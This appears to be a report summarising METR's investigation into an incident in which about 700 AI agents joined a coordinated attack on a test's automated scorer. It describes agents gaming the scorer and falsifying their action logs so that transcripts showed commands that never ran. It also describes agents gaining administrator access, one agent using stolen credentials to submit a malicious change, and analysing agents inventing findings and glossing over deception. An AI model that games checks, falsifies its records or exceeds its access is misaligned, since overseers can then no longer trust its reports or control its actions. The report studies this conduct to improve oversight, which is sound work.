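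These links also let the researchers estimate how much activity was missing from their collection of transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had small gaps, so the collection contained only a little over 90% of that activity. The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened, so the researchers reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

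METR concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the test's automated scorer worked than in stealing its answers. Investigators who saw only the actions could hardly have told these motives apart, so the case supports keeping the raw reasoning. Agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and recognised that the attack was outside their task. They were very interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but not in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, and agents in another incident might be less candid.

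Some agents found a way to falsify the record of their actions, making a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one, the displayed command should have returned the word "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". A chain of hashes would not have exposed this, because the entry was already false when the system first stored it. The harness's record of a tool call is more reliable than the model's account only if the agent can't interfere with the program that runs the call.

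All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out subtler ones, and their automated search had missed some known cases, so the 7% figure is probably too low. They saw no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages or edited transcripts, but could not rule it out. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

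Most transcripts were so long that the researchers could read only a small part of them, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two collections of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with an innocent description, and the analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

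GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found no specific case in which it had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed one. The results also depended on how the investigators framed the question. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches put the share at around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of manipulating the scorer.

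Even with all this material, the investigators could not answer some questions. A large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. They also had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they could not replay a step with a changed input to test what had caused a decision. The agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, which a developer would need to know to make a lasting repair.
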